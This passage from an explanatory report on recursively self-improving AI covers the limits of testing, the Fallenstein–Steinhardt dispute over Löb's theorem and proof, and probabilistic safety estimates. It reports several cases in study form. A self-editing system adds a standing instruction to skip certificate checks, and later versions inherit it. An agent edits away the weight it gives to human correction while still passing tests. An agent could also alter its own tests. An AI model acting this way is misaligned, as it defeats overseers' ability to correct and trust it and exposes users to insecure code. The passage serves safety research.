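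The programs could still improve under these precautions. Over 288 matched comparisons, the methods with full testing ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting the cost of the tests. But the language model that edited the programs never changed, and people supplied the rules, the tests and a correct starting program. An agent that rewrites itself could also alter the editor and the tests.

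The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno on a system that edits its own improvement procedure. They gave the system benchmark tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed, and it added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The survey finds that evaluations of such systems mostly measure gains in ability and seldom also examine whether safety constraints survive.

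### What a passed test shows about the goal

A passed test shows that a program behaved acceptably in the situations tested, but programs with different goals can behave the same way in those situations. In the register task, an agent that wants the registers to hold 2 and 6 and an agent that wants to pass the test both write 2 and 6. Their behavior differs only outside the test. More tests can put an upper bound on how often a program fails in situations like those tested, but not in situations that arise only after the agent has become more capable.

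Behavioural tests also provide little evidence about later versions of an agent. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider an agent that learns both from success at its task and from human correction. Through a series of edits, it reduces the weight it gives to correction almost to zero. It still does its task well and passes the usual tests, but correcting it has hardly any effect. They argue that evaluators should also check whether a fixed amount of correction still changes the agent's later behaviour.

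Proof would not have made the stored permission answers safe under the new rules. A parent could have proved the program correct from the axiom that a permission changes only when the token does, but the new kind of permission makes that axiom false, so the proof would no longer guarantee anything. A proof does list such assumptions, so the designers know which ones to watch, whereas a test score leaves them hidden. But a new test can reveal the failure of an assumption that nobody thought to write down.

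### The dispute over the need for proof

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification, challenged the emphasis on Löb's theorem in an online exchange with Fallenstein. He argued that people predict their own and one another's behaviour fairly reliably without formal proofs, and that it is unclear why an AI should be different. Program verification also works well in practice despite Rice's theorem, because programmers can choose programs that are easy to verify.

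He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into a few groups and listing every move between groups that a new program might cause, including too many moves rather than too few. In the register task, the groups could be "both registers hold 0", "they hold 2 and 6" and "they hold anything else". If no series of listed moves leads from the first group to the last, the program is safe. A computer can check this quickly, and the argument requires no reasoning about what the program will prove.

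Fallenstein replied that the obstacle comes from Löb's theorem and has nothing to do with Rice's theorem. Steinhardt's method requires the parent to understand in detail how the new program works, and the first AI in a chain can't do that for the millionth. It has to argue instead that each AI reasons correctly about the next, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that argument.

Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Fallenstein's example was a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself far more intelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected it either to lose its values along the way or to refuse most of the changes because it couldn't be confident enough in them. Steinhardt accepted, with some qualifications, that this was the main disagreement,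 but thought there was probably a way of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to formal logic and still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Demski and colleagues' theorems about expected utility are one attempt to find an alternative to formal proof.

Steinhardt's more basic complaint was that the case for studying the obstacle was very abstract, while every concrete example he knew from program analysis was evidence against it. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic AI that meets the obstacle, saying that nobody could yet write one down. The later successes with CompCert and xv6 support Steinhardt's view of what verification can do. But they don't refute Fallenstein's point, because neither a compiler nor an operating system kernel decides whether to trust its own successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't settle the disagreement either, because it avoids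 the obstacle by not requiring proofs and so loses the guarantee they were meant to provide.

Another participant described an AI that bakes cakes with a robot arm, in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may also edit its own code, including the module, if the module approves. The participant asked whether the module would really forbid replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one, when it is easy to prove that both give the same results. If the module requires proof that the edited AI is safe, it runs into the Löbian obstacle, as it would even for the unedited AI. If it accepts a negligible risk instead, it can approve the faster routine, but it needs some way to stop negligible risks from adding up over a million edits.

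Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also considers it difficult to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it. One reason to prefer this approach is that a proof about the outside world depends on the probabilities its axioms assume. For example, Schmidhuber's machine can prove that a certain input will arrive within a certain time with a probability above 99.8%, but only from axioms about how the environment behaves, and those axioms may be wrong.

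Defenders of proof can reply that it is most useful where assumptions about the world matter least, in reasoning about source code and about rewrites inside a computer chip. Estimating the probability of failure also requires such assumptions, and the estimate would have to be extremely precise. Over a million rewrites, the goal will probably be corrupted if the risk per rewrite is one in a million, but will probably survive if the risk is one in 100 million.
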